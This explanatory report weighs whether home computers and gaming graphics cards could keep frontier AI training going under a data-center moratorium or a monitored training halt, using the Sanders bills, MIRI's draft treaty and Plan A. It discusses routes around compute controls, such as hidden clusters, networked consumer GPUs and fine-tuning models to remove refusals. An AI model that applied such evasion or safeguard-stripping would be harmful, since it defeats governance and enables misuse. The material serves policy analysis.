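# Could consumer hardware keep frontier AI advancing during a data-center freeze?

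## What a data-center freeze would stop, and what would be left

In early 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he would seek a moratorium on new data centers in the United States. Data centers are warehouse-sized buildings that hold the specialized chips used to train and run modern AI, often tens of thousands or more on one site. Sanders's reasons ranged from lost jobs to the chance that superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at practically every mental task, could escape human control. On LessWrong, an internet forum where people have argued about that danger for many years, commenters asked whether a moratorium would end the race to superintelligence or only slow it.

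The doubters argued that AI improves partly through more computing power and partly through better algorithms, and that a data-center freeze would not restrict the algorithms. They expected that if algorithms kept improving, one good computer would eventually be able to do a job that now takes a data center, though more slowly, and people already have hundreds of millions of good computers at home. Others replied that researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments on big machines, so a freeze would slow the algorithms too, and home computers might not be able to do such jobs for a very long time. Most of the doubters still liked the idea of a moratorium. They disagreed about how much time it would provide, and about whether it could last forever without controls on ordinary computers.

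People use "freeze" for several quite different rules, and home computers matter a great deal under some of them and barely at all under others.

### The two Sanders bills

Sanders's bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop the "construction or upgrading" of AI data centers from the day it became law. Work could resume only after Congress passed laws that expressly ended the moratorium and met a long list of conditions (federal approval of AI products before release, measures against job losses, no increase in household electricity bills, a local veto over new sites). Data centers already in operation could keep running.

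The bill's definition of a data center would not cover gaming computers in 40,000 separately owned homes, whatever they were computing together. A data center must occupy one site or connected sites, under common ownership or control. It must also either be used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", or be able to draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI work. The same 40,000 computers in one warehouse would draw about 20 megawatts, at 500 watts each. That warehouse might well count as a data center, since the bill puts no number on "at scale".

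The Moratorium Act does not define "upgrading." If swapping old chips for new ones counts, American data centers would keep roughly the computing power they had on the day of enactment. If it doesn't, operators could keep adding computing power inside existing buildings for as long as newer chips did more work per watt. The Act would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each data center's water use, energy use, noise, wages and financing, but the reports need not include the number of chips or what anyone trains on them. The bill mostly regulates buildings, and the main exception is a ban on exporting chips and computers for large-scale AI use to countries without comparable laws.

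Sanders introduced the bill on March 25, 2026. An Associated Press story published by PBS that day, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), called it unlikely to advance in either chamber. At the end of August, LegiScan's entry for the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), still showed no Senate action beyond referral to the Commerce Committee. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version with nine cosponsors on June 24, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and it went to committee the same day. Local restrictions have done far better. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data center development, as Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI,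 Demands Ban*. But a data center rejected by one county may simply be built in a neighboring one.

Sanders's other bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would restrict AI systems themselves. He unveiled it with Representative Greg Casar of Texas on September 23, 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems and pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level department had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison.

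The bill would cover less capable systems than its title suggests. According to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In their press release, the sponsors say today's models automate such research, so on its face the ban would cover products now on the market. Casar says in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Both can be true, since plenty of AI software has none of the six traits, but Reason's reading seems more accurate for the most capable models.

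The word "possess" would extend this law to home computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters (the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves). Someone who kept a model with one of the listed traits on a gaming computer would be breaking this law, but the moratorium would not apply to them. The ban may be hard to enforce, because in their summary Sanders and Casar give the new department the job of monitoring frontier systems but describe no way to find copies on private machines.

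As of December 2, 2026, the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so both this bill and the moratorium would have to be reintroduced. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. It would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar has floated a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that designs better AI, which he thinks might attract some Republicans.

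### Stopping construction and stopping training

The Moratorium Act is an example of a construction moratorium, which bans new data centers but lets existing ones keep running. A training halt goes much further by also banning large training runs and putting existing AI chips under monitoring.

The most detailed plan for a training halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the total computation in any training run. Intelligence services and police would locate existing AI chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition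 would track new chips from the factory and monitor chips in use to tell whether they were running an existing model, which would stay legal, or training a new one. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, so the LessWrong objection about algorithms is weaker against MIRI's plan than against the Sanders moratorium.

Under a construction moratorium, consumer hardware hardly matters. A company that already has a hundred thousand data-center chips connected in one place has no use for scattered gaming computers. It would train its next model in its existing data centers, so progress would continue, though presumably more slowly than if it could build more. Foreign developers could also make up for an American freeze much faster than home computers could. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States alone stopped AI development entirely, the nearest Chinese company would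 catch up in around six months, and nobody on either side of the argument expects home computers to do anything comparable in that time.

Under a training halt, by contrast, nobody could use the big clusters for a forbidden run if the monitoring works, and consumer hardware would be most of what stays unmonitored. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized and because frontier development takes thousands of them. That reasoning doesn't extend to gaming computers, which are cheap and widespread and which people have innocent reasons to own. This doesn't establish that gaming computers could be used for frontier development.

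Developers could also evade a training halt by using secret data centers or small private clusters built from a handful of data-center chips. This report does not count those clusters as consumer hardware, even if they are in someone's home. Consumer hardware means computers and parts sold to households, above all gaming graphics cards. The distinction matters for enforcement because a government could track every data-center chip from the factory onward without tracking gaming computers.

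### How much computation each stage takes

Computation is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Each one is an addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can do per second. A slow chip can do as much total work as a fast one if it runs for longer.

Different kinds of chips are usually measured against Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that can do about 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Hardware with ten times that total speed counts as ten H100-equivalents. An H100 running at full speed for a year does about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the most that their agreement would allow. That much computation would take about 130 H100s running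 at full speed for a year, or perhaps 300 in practice, because chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. Counting in H100-equivalents leaves out this waiting time and differences in memory, so gaming cards that add up to one H100 on paper cannot necessarily do the work of one.

Making a large language model starts with pretraining. The model reads an enormous quantity of text, predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts its parameters a little after each batch of errors. A standard rule of thumb puts the cost at six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

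6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

(Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and then only that fraction counts.)

Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts problems in fields such as mathematics or programming, an automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This stage used to add little to the total computation, but it has grown quickly since developers began building "reasoning" models in late 2024, and for some models it has approached the amount used in pretraining. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which separate machines can do without constantly exchanging data. Reinforcement learning therefore suits scattered computers better than pretraining does.

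Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, specialized set of examples, to teach it a style or subject or to stop it from refusing certain requests. The same rule of thumb applies, but with far fewer tokens. Ten million tokens, a generous amount for many purposes, would take 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the model above, which is a millionth of its pretraining compute and less than two hours' work for one H100 at full speed. At home, fitting a big model into a graphics card's memory is harder than supplying the compute.

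Running a finished model, called inference, takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which an H100 running at its nominal speed would complete in a fifth of a second. Training the model took as much computation as 30 billion such answers. A service that gave a billion answers a day would use that much in a month, so a company can easily use more computation running models than training them, while one person with one computer uses a trivial amount by comparison.

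Pretraining has traditionally been the largest single computing job, though reinforcement learning is catching up. Both are far larger than fine-tuning or private use. These figures exclude experiment compute, which developers use to test ideas before committing to a final run. At a leading company, the amount can be large.

### What people might do with home machines

Sentences like "AI will continue on home computers" run together three activities with very different requirements.

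The most demanding project would be to train a frontier model more capable than any that existed when the freeze began. Its organizers would have to match or beat what the best data centers had done before the freeze, or find a method so much better that they didn't need to. They would also have to coordinate thousands or millions of computers over home internet connections and, under a training halt, hide the project from the authorities.

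Supporting research requires less hardware. Someone with a single graphics card can test a new training method on a small model and publish the result. Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so these tests are a poor substitute for a big laboratory's experiments. But once a discovery is public, anyone with more hardware can use it, including someone with a hidden data center.

People already run and adapt existing models at home. A freeze on construction or training would not remove the open-weight models they have downloaded.

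The dangers differ as well. Frontier risk comes from models more capable than any that existed when the freeze began. Proliferation risk comes from existing capabilities reaching many more people, for instance when someone strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and uses it to break into computers. Scher and colleagues make a similar distinction when they rank the threats. They think humanity could probably survive even catastrophic misuse of AI as a tool, but they do not think it would survive a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Someone who shares that ranking will care mostly about whether home machines can push past the frontier, but anyone more worried about next year's cyberattacks has reason to care about home machines that never come close to it.

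Training a new frontier model creates frontier risk directly, while running an old one mostly creates proliferation risk. Research can add to both, because a more efficient method lets large computers train more capable models and lets small ones do what only large ones could do before. An effective training halt could also have the odd side effect of letting home machines catch up with the frontier. Normally, by the time home machines can train a model as good as the best of some years ago, the frontier has moved on. During a halt the frontier would stay still, so every improvement in home hardware or algorithms would close some of the gap, and home machines could in time train a model as good as the best one in existence.

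## The case that home machines cannot reach the frontier

MIRI and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", both want governments to control AI through its chips but leave ordinary home computers alone. They think building a forbidden frontier model would take so many home computers that nobody could gather them unnoticed.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes "Plan A", which the group recommends but does not predict. The United States and China would locate nearly all existing AI chips, move them into data centers that each side could inspect, and decide together how fast AI may advance. Superintelligence would then arrive around 2040 instead of around 2030. Unlike MIRI, the group would let companies keep training more capable models in the inspected data centers until a long pause in the mid-2030s, under a limit that the two countries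 would raise together.

### Five to ten percent of the world's phones and computers

Critics of Plan A asked whether they would soon need a license to buy a laptop. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027" and contributed some of Plan A's text, answered them in a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world today, linked together. That is hundreds of millions of machines, since people own several billion. Alexander can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many, but not secretly, and he concludes that today's consumer hardware needs no controls.

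Alexander does not give the calculation. Any estimate of this kind has to assume a size for the training run, a time limit, a total speed for the world's devices, and some loss of speed when they work together over the internet:

share of devices = training compute ÷ (total speed of all devices × running time × fraction of speed left after losses).

The share needed doubles if the run is twice as large and halves if the run can take twice as long. Alexander writes of overcoming "diminishing returns through sheer scale", so Plan A's estimate presumably assumes large losses. The estimate also applies only to the frontier and hardware of 2026.

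A percentage of devices can be misleading because a computer with a good graphics card can do far more training than a phone. Organizers who recruited only gaming computers would need fewer machines than "5 to 10% of everything" suggests, but the same total computing power. Alexander later treats the figure as an amount of hardware that a single actor might acquire.

Plan A is much more concerned with hidden data-center chips. It estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and assumes that a cheating government would put the rest to the most dangerous use it could. In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. In an online discussion of the plan, the AI Futures Project said the secret project would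 advance slowly because it would have so little computing power, a key driver of progress. The group calculates that the project would need more than a decade to win a decisive advantage.

If a secret project with professional staff and half a million H100-equivalents would need that long, a network of volunteers doesn't look very threatening. Even if ten gaming cards were as good as one H100, the volunteers would need five million cards to match the project's nominal computing power, and those cards would be connected over home internet.

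### Why the machines would be hard to combine and hard to hide

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while Nvidia's RTX 5080, an expensive gaming card, has 16, and most phones and laptops have less usable memory than that. Training takes much more memory than running a finished model because, besides the parameters, the computer has to store the latest corrections to them and running averages that keep the corrections steady. Together these commonly take about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.6 terabytes, which would fill 20 H100s or 100 RTX 5080s, before counting intermediate results.

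Machines that train one model together must also keep combining their corrections. In a data center, the links between them carry hundreds of gigabits per second. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would take about 22 hours to send one full set of corrections for the same model, at two bytes per parameter. In ordinary training, the machines exchange corrections after every batch of text, many thousands of times. Alexander puts the largest successful decentralized run at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and its organizers used data-center chips in several locations, not home computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes methods that ease both the memory and connection problems.

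The organizers would also have to manage computers that differ in speed and memory, and whose owners switch them off or need them for other things. They would have to give each machine a suitable share of the work, replace the ones that dropped out, and catch wrong results, whether from faults or sabotage. Gaming cards, which run on chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), cause problems even when a company collects them in one building. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists driver software, the physical shape of the cards, and license terms that forbid data-center use. According to the study, a company could deal with these problems with enough engineering work.

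Alexander's argument depends most on the difficulty of keeping such a project secret. Limited memory, slow connections and unreliable machines all increase the number of computers a project needs, and each additional computer has an owner who might notice or talk. Recruiting more people could make up for weak hardware, but it would also make the project easier to find.

### Why MIRI would tolerate 16 H100s

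MIRI has published two versions of its draft treaty, one to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and a later, longer one by Scher and colleagues. Under both, people could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without supervision, but anyone with a larger cluster would have to move it into a monitored facility. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the longer version, developers would need approval and monitoring for any training run above 10²² FLOP, and nobody could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10²³ FLOP.

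The drafters chose 16 partly by working out how long such a cluster would take to reach those limits. They assumed training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and they assumed that the chips would achieve half their nominal speed. The doubling and the halving cancel out, so 16 chips deliver

16 × 990 × 10¹² ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

At that rate, someone with an undeclared cluster could reach 10²² FLOP, where a run is supposed to be monitored, in 7.3 days. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, where runs are banned outright, would take two years, which the drafters consider somewhat impractical. They call the assumptions behind these estimates realistic but optimistic.

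Even 10²⁴ FLOP is far below the frontier. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each. Sixteen H100s would take twenty years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

The limit also leaves nearly everyone who owns a computer for ordinary reasons unaffected. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A collection of old game consoles would not reach that level. A much lower limit would be hard to enforce. The drafters think inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. The choice of 16 is therefore partly a concession to what inspectors can do. The book describes eight as clearly safe, and the drafters say the limit might have to come down to that number.

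Networking enough gaming computers together could still break the treaty. *Article II* defines chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", even in different buildings, and its definition of an AI chip includes GPUs. A few hundred people training one model from their homes could therefore be running an illegal cluster.

MIRI would restrict research on decentralized training as well as on better algorithms. It considers 16 chips plausibly safe when governments combine the limit with these research bans, and does not claim that small clusters would be safe if research continued freely. Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to publication. It aims to slow the improvement of algorithms, but would make companies publish whatever research went into their models. People with home computers would then know how to build a frontier model and would mainly lack the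 computing power.

### How far gaming cards trail an H100

The number of gaming computers needed to exceed 16 H100-equivalents depends on how much slower a gaming card is than an H100. A reader of the book's draft treaty objected to the comparison of the H100 with consumer CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. The reader said that graphics cards would reach the ban's limit first, and that an H100 is surely not thousands of times better than one of those.

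One drafter of that part of the treaty agreed that the gap between an H100 and a top consumer card is not a thousandfold and "probably isn't even 10x". The drafter still defended the comparison with average computers because it bears on how much the treaty would burden the public. In the drafter's view, banning the best gaming cards would be tolerable, but banning laptops would be very burdensome or impossible. The drafter guessed that an H100 is 3 to 300 times better than most laptops at AI work, but knew of no good study. Nvidia also sells desktop cards for AI that often perform within a factor of three of its data-center chips, and the drafter expected the treaty to cover those.

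The H100 and the RTX 5080 both do roughly 50 trillion FLOP per second in general 32-bit arithmetic, but developers train AI mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, for which the H100 has special circuits. Another participant cited the similar speeds to argue that the H100's real advantage was memory, but later conceded having overlooked the special circuits and the H100's faster memory.

Other estimates fit the drafter's answer. In its summary, MIRI puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of "most consumer PC hardware", which seems about right for good gaming cards but too small a gap for ordinary laptops. IAPS estimated that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times faster than consumer GPUs in 2025 and about five times faster in 2035. Alexander, however, writes of combining "hundreds of smaller chips" to equal one H100, which could be true of phones but does not fit gaming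 cards.

On paper, one H100 equals three to ten good gaming cards, so 16 H100s equal roughly 50 to 160. One household won't have that many, but a large gaming café might. The case against home machines therefore has to rest on the enormous number of cards a frontier run would need and the difficulty of making them work together, rather than on the weakness of each card.

The IAPS study suggests what gaming cards could do if they were much easier to combine. It considers a scenario in which Chinese buyers stockpile as many consumer GPUs as they can and put them in data centers. It finds that a well-funded effort might collect hundreds of thousands or even millions over ten years. The study, written before GPT-5 came out, estimates that this would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model using as much computing power as it projected for GPT-5. The buyers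 would still fall behind the frontier.

The study supports the view that home machines can't keep up, since the same cards would do worse in people's homes. But the buyers in the study fall behind because other companies keep advancing, which a training halt would prevent. A group five years behind would then catch up in five years. Home networks might be too inefficient to do even that, but the study doesn't rule out their catching up.

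### If production of consumer hardware doubles

Plan A doesn't treat home machines as permanently harmless. Astral Codex Ten describes the plan's concern that chips and algorithms will keep improving until someone can train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns. A few hidden machines could then defeat any agreement between governments. This is one reason the plan calls for using the time gained by its deal within a few decades at most.

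They also warn that an AI-driven economic boom might increase consumer hardware production so much that one actor could acquire, unnoticed, as much computing power as 5 to 10% of the world's 2026 devices. If production seemed on track to roughly double from its current level, they think governments might need to cap sales through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips. Astral Codex Ten puts that doubling in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, even without a boom. That is several years before Plan A is due to end, so its authors should expect this problem while the deal is still in force.

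Once the world's devices had doubled in total computing power, the same training run would take 2.5 to 5% of them. That would still be very hard to hide, so the authors' warning is more cautious than Alexander's argument about secrecy seems to require. The caution makes sense if training methods also improve in the meantime, because halving the computation a run needs reduces the number of machines as much as doubling their speed does.

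## The case that better algorithms will bring dangerous training to home machines

If a better method can halve the number of machines a training run needs, further improvements might keep halving it until one machine is enough. Adam Scholl, writing on LessWrong, thinks it is "probably possible in principle to train superintelligence on a laptop" and worries that people who want to halt AI seldom mention this. He still supports banning AI data centers, because he thinks training is so inefficient today that controls about as intrusive as international nuclear inspections could slow AI by years, perhaps decades. But he expects someone to build superintelligence eventually unless governments control ordinary computers much more tightly than that, so he thinks humanity will probably have to learn to make it safe.

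Scholl claims that a sufficiently efficient algorithm exists. This doesn't imply that researchers could find it without large experiments, or that they would find it within years. A training halt could still hold off superintelligence for a long time if finding the algorithm requires a data center or takes a century.

### What the brain suggests about one gaming computer

The best evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and learns language from a tiny fraction of the text that a large language model reads. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, estimated the hardware needed for human-level AI in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090, then Nvidia's top gaming card, would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed.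 For a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033, he gave an 85% chance of at least a fifth of human speed. By "human-level," he means that the AI can do original science about as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

Byrnes starts from the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. He assumes that each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals per second, and that a computer could reproduce the effect of one signal with one FLOP. The brain then does the equivalent of

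10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

By the measure Byrnes uses, an RTX 4090 does about 8 × 10¹³.

The assumption of one FLOP per signal is the low end of a range that runs up to 100. At the top of the range, matching the brain could take more than a hundred cards. Byrnes defends the low figure by pointing out that a laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, he argues, a program that did what the brain does would not need to simulate neurons. He guesses that this alone might cut the requirement by a factor of 100, though he admits he doesn't justify the number.

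Byrnes's estimate of memory is shakier. He first thought an adult brain stored at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, which would fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who supposedly memorized thousands of books almost word for word. That much would not fit on the card, but Byrnes kept his odds the same, saying he had already allowed for errors of this size. He also concedes that synapses might be the right thing to count, in which case the AI could need 10 to 100 terabytes, or the memory of roughly 400 to 4,000 such cards.

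When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on Metaculus, a site where people predict future events, was much higher. It was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 300 H100s, five years after its first demonstration. The comparison with the brain is therefore fairly good evidence that a small cluster could run human-level AI, but weaker evidence that a single gaming PC could.

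One artificial scientist thinking at human speed would not be a superintelligence either. Byrnes worries about a single card partly because people could copy the software to so many other cards. About 130,000 RTX 4090s had apparently been sold by the time he wrote, mostly to individuals.

### Running is not training

Byrnes's 75% estimate applies to running a finished model, and he gives no odds that a gaming PC could train one. The estimate is about what hardware would be enough roughly three years after it became widely known how to build such an AI, so it leaves out the chance that nobody works out how to build it.

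Training today's kind of AI takes far more computation than running it. Byrnes cites an estimate by the researcher Holden Karnofsky that training an AI might take several hundred million times as much computation as having it do a year's work. For people the ratio is about 20, since raising a newborn to be a competent engineer takes about 20 years. A computer just able to run an AI at human speed would need several hundred million years to train it at Karnofsky's ratio, but only about 20 years if AI could learn at the human ratio.

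Byrnes doubts that this difference matters much for regulation. Even if only a few big developers could train such a model, he expects its parameters to leak, after which many people could fine-tune it cheaply. That worry is reasonable under a construction moratorium. Under an effective training halt, however, developers would have no such model to leak, and home machines would have to do the original training.

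In June 2025 Byrnes argued that they probably could. He now guessed that something like one gaming card would be enough to train human-level AI from scratch as well as run it, and that training would take a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. He does not think large language models will ever reach human level, however big they become. He expects a different kind of learning algorithm to get there, similar to that of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He thinks training on one card might take many months, but he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which would be legal without supervision under MIRI's limit of 16.

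### A gap of eight orders of magnitude

In the LessWrong discussion of Scholl's claim, one participant roughly estimated that a well-equipped future laptop might do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about as much as one H100 does now. A big training cluster today does perhaps 10²⁰, and a future one might do 10²³, which would make it 100 million times faster than the future laptop. The participant thought this gap was "not all that crazy", and that anyone confident that a data center could train superintelligence should expect that a laptop could too, unless they had a specific reason to think otherwise.

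If the cluster needed 100 days to train a superintelligence, the laptop would need about 27 million years to do the same computation. Training it on the laptop in one year would require an algorithm about 27 million times more efficient.

The brain is the main reason to think such an algorithm possible. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, twenty years of growing up add up to

10¹⁴ × 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP.

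The cluster's 100-day run would take about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 14 million times as much. An algorithm that learned with as little compute as Byrnes thinks people need would close most of the gap, and the laptop could finish in about two years. But the person in this calculation becomes an engineer, while the cluster is supposed to produce a superintelligence.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the choice of machines. A cluster of 10²³ FLOP per second would equal 100 million H100s, half of what the world has at the start of 2029 in Plan A's scenario. If today's clusters were big enough, the gap would be five orders of magnitude. Another participant pointed out that hardware a hundred or a thousand times more powerful than a single laptop would barely count as a data center, and it would narrow the gap by two or three orders of magnitude.

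### What evolution had already learned

The 20-year calculation leaves out what a newborn's brain inherits from evolution. One reply to Scholl compared training superintelligence on a laptop to growing a particular strain of *Streptococcus* in a garage, which someone could perhaps do, but only if they had a strain to start from. On this view, a child learns quickly because much of the learning happened during evolution and was passed on in the genome.

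Byrnes answers that the genome is too small to hold much. Humans have around 25,000 genes, which have to describe the whole body as well as the brain. The same brain design also lets people farm and build computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors evolved to do. He thinks evolution supplied a learning algorithm and some well-chosen settings, which a small team could work out by trial and error.

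Byrnes's answer is persuasive about how much information evolution could have stored, but much less so about how hard the search was. Even a short algorithm can take a huge number of failed attempts to find, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years of animals to test. So the evolution argument only slightly weakens the claim that an efficient algorithm exists, but it gives a better reason to doubt that a small team could find one.

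The person who made the *Streptococcus* comparison also suggested that someone might get around the problem by gathering components already trained elsewhere and finishing the training on a laptop in weeks or months. Open-weight models are an obvious source, since data centers have already done the most compute-intensive part of their training. Using them would help only if language models are a useful starting point, which Byrnes doubts.

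Another participant objected that superintelligence would require too much trial and error. A model can learn to write like people by imitating human text, but no superintelligent text exists for it to imitate, so it would have to improve through reinforcement learning on very hard problems. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and each attempt at a problem runs to 100,000 tokens. At two FLOP per parameter per token, an attempt takes 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 20 seconds on the future laptop at full speed. The laptop could make about 1.6 million attempts in a year if it spent no time learning from them. If the problems were long projects that took 10 million tokens each, it could make only about 16,000 attempts a year.

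This objection is strong against training superintelligence on a laptop with current methods, but weaker against a new algorithm, because people become experts after far fewer attempts than that. Byrnes also expects his brain-like AI to learn largely by trial and error, and compares it to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess from scratch. His argument requires the AI to learn far more from each attempt than today's models do.

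### Whether small experiments could find it

One reader of the thread noticed that Scholl and Byrnes might be predicting different things. Training a superintelligence on one PC may become possible after years of expensive experiments on bigger machines, or it may be possible without them. A training halt would block those experiments, so it could prevent the first outcome but not the second.

Past progress suggests that large experiments matter. Algorithmic progress produced an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but the small-scale tests in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could explain less than a tenfold gain. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the improvement to innovations that help more at larger scale. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a critic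 warned that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to make limits on data centers useless. Another participant thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

Byrnes himself describes a discovery that required big machines. Until 2022, developers used the wrong balance between a model's size and the amount of its training text. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he suggests that the mistake lasted for years partly because it made little difference in small models and partly because finding it required a series of massive training runs.

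But these are examples from language models, which need a lot of computation to do anything impressive. An algorithm that could train a superintelligence on a laptop could also be tested on one. Byrnes expects that researchers could therefore improve such an algorithm much faster than they can improve language models. He also points out that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on massive ones, so a startup or university group might well find it first.

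Tests that need little compute are most useful once someone has a version of the algorithm that works a little. Byrnes thinks that getting that far is most of the work, and that going from there to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years. Until they have a version that works a little, researchers might be unable to tell a promising idea from a useless one. One participant in the debate over the Sanders moratorium argued that today's models lack some part of intelligence, and that only bigger models and close study of their training would reveal what it is. This person compared searching without them to "throwing darts with the lights off". Neither side has an example of the kind of algorithm they're arguing about, so the history of language models can't show which side is right.

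### Years or decades

An algorithm can go undiscovered for a very long time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, once said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually fit human-level AI onto a home computer from 1995. He thought getting close to that might take a hundred or a thousand years.

Byrnes forecasts that his new kind of AI will take "probably 5 to 25 years", but warns that nobody knows. If he is right about the history of today's methods, refining them is unlikely to get there as quickly. He credits improvements in the core learning algorithm with perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, not counting the switch to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. At that rate, closing a gap of eight orders of magnitude would take more than 60 years. Other estimates of progress are much faster. A threefold gain per year would close the gap in 17 years, and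 the 16- to 60-fold yearly gains in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) would close it in about five to seven. Projecting these rates forward is risky because they all come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a further reason for caution.

The AI Futures Project thinks a sudden jump is unlikely. It replied to people worried about brain-like AI that radical new designs that need far less computation than the frontier have historically been rare. People have also long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are unusual, but he gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples of simple ideas that could have come much earlier.

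Past failures may be a poor guide, however, because researchers have only recently been able to afford the relevant experiments. In 2025 one of Byrnes's critics estimated a human lifetime of computation at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about five times the figure above, and its cost at around $200,000. The critic expected the cost to fall to about $30,000 within five years, which would let many more groups try training runs of that size. Even so, the critic didn't think these reasons alone justified more than about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years.

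The AI Futures Project said it would worry more if there were reason to expect much more effort to go into the search for a more efficient algorithm. Existing AI models could supply some of that effort, even during a training halt. Byrnes expects language models to remain ordinary research tools. If they turn out to be more capable than that, they could continue the search unless governments restricted the research too, as MIRI proposes and as Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in reply to Scholl.

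## How much training consumer graphics cards could do

Unless somebody finds a radically better algorithm, training a model on home computers will take about as much computation as training it in a data center. The world's gaming cards could in theory supply it. Roughly 1.5 million of the best ones, running for a year, would match a frontier run of late 2026, and people probably own about that much hardware already. Getting the cards to work together on one model is much harder, mainly because each card can hold only a small part of the model and has poor connections to the others.

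### A gaming card beside a data-center chip

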